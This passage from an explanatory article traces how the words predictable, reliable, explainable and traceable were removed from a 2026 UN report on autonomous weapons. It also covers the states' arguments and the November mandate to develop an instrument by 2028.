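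Utrecht University suggested dropping the labels and covering their substance elsewhere in the text. It thought existing paragraphs on anticipating effects, testing weapons and understanding their limits already covered most of what "predictable", "reliable" and "explainable" were meant to achieve. Those paragraphs did not cover traceability, so Utrecht proposed a sentence asking states to keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. That sentence would probably have been more useful to an investigator than the word "traceable".

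The United States objected to the substance as well as the vocabulary. Its delegation was willing to work with some of the concepts if the text explained how they served distinction, proportionality and precautions. It would not accept a free-standing duty to understand a weapon, because it found no such duty in existing law. Ireland replied that humanitarian law is "a floor, not a ceiling", and that the convention exists to develop the law for particular weapons. The ICRC cited the convention's protocol on mines, which restates the general rules and then adds restrictions specific to mines.

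Ireland and the ICRC had the stronger argument on this point, because specific rules for mines would have been pointless if general law had already contained them. The paragraph was also only a recommendation. But the US was entitled to refuse a new rule, and under the convention's consensus procedure its refusal could keep the paragraph out.

### How the words disappeared

On Thursday 3 September the Chair presented a revised draft without the word "explainable". The draft still called for weapons to work in an "adequately reliable" manner and to be predictable and traceable. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the word's removal, though Chile was ready to join a consensus on the text as a whole.

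The United States then said it would prefer to delete the whole paragraph, and that keeping the concepts would take much more work. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable". Pakistan answered that it was not seeking absolute predictability and would consider any qualifier, but could not see how anyone would ensure accountability without traceability. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with the law, for instance when assessing collateral damage, if it could not predict what its weapons would do.

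Pakistan offered a qualifier that might have satisfied France and Turkey, but it did little to address the United States' main objection, which was to the paragraph's legal basis.

The group adopted its report by consensus on Friday 4 September, according to the Chair, though Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It also dropped references to the design and development of weapons, and to ethical considerations.

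According to IANS, the *Washington Post* reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and had "predictable" and "reliable" removed, along with a provision that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The session was closed to civil society observers, and the UN's cameras were off. The newspaper relied on documents and three unnamed people, and neither government responded to its questions. Its account is therefore hard to check, but the record from the day before shows that the United States preferred to delete the paragraph.

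Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란* adds that the deleted provisions resembled parts of the Pentagon's own 2023 directive. In Geneva, the United States was resisting some of what it asked of its own officials. These positions are compatible, since a government can follow a practice without accepting that the law requires it. The US delegation made that distinction when it objected that another paragraph, on investigating incidents, turned good practice into an obligation. A government can also rewrite its own directive whenever it likes, as Washington was then doing. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch explained the US position less charitably, saying that the country prefers voluntary guidelines when it wants to keep a military and technological advantage.

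The report kept part of the idea. Presenting it a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Chair said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "can be understood". Utrecht University had said that similar wording in the earlier draft already covered explainability. A state that took the requirement seriously would have to do, before an attack, much of what "explainable" would have required. The wording gives less guidance on what to record for investigators afterwards.

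### The mandate to 2028

The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report.

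The meeting ended early on Saturday 21 November with a compromise. A News reports that an expert group will have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which may be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026.

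Austria warned in September that another mandate merely to discuss the subject would settle nothing. The November mandate is stronger because it calls for an instrument, but it does not require that instrument to be binding. Until states agree on one, the general rules of humanitarian law continue to apply to these weapons without a dedicated treaty.

The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate binding rules at once. It urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC counted a weapon as unpredictable if people could not sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Explaining a weapon's effects requires less knowledge than explaining its choices. An officer might be able to explain that a weapon will attack any heavy vehicle within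 two kilometres, and why that would be dangerous near a bus route, without knowing how its network recognizes one. But if the network also reacts to pipes, the officer's account of the effects is wrong, and discovering the error may require investigating the network's choices.

The new expert group can bring the four words back. Ireland had fought to keep them in the September text so that its successors could carry them forward. But the convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single state can block a rule that the other 127 want. Something like the American proposal from September might get through. It would have recommended testing weapons for reliability so that people could understand their capabilities, limitations and effects, and use them in line with the rules on attack. Explainability may have a better chance of returning as a reason for particular tests and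 records than as a requirement of its own.
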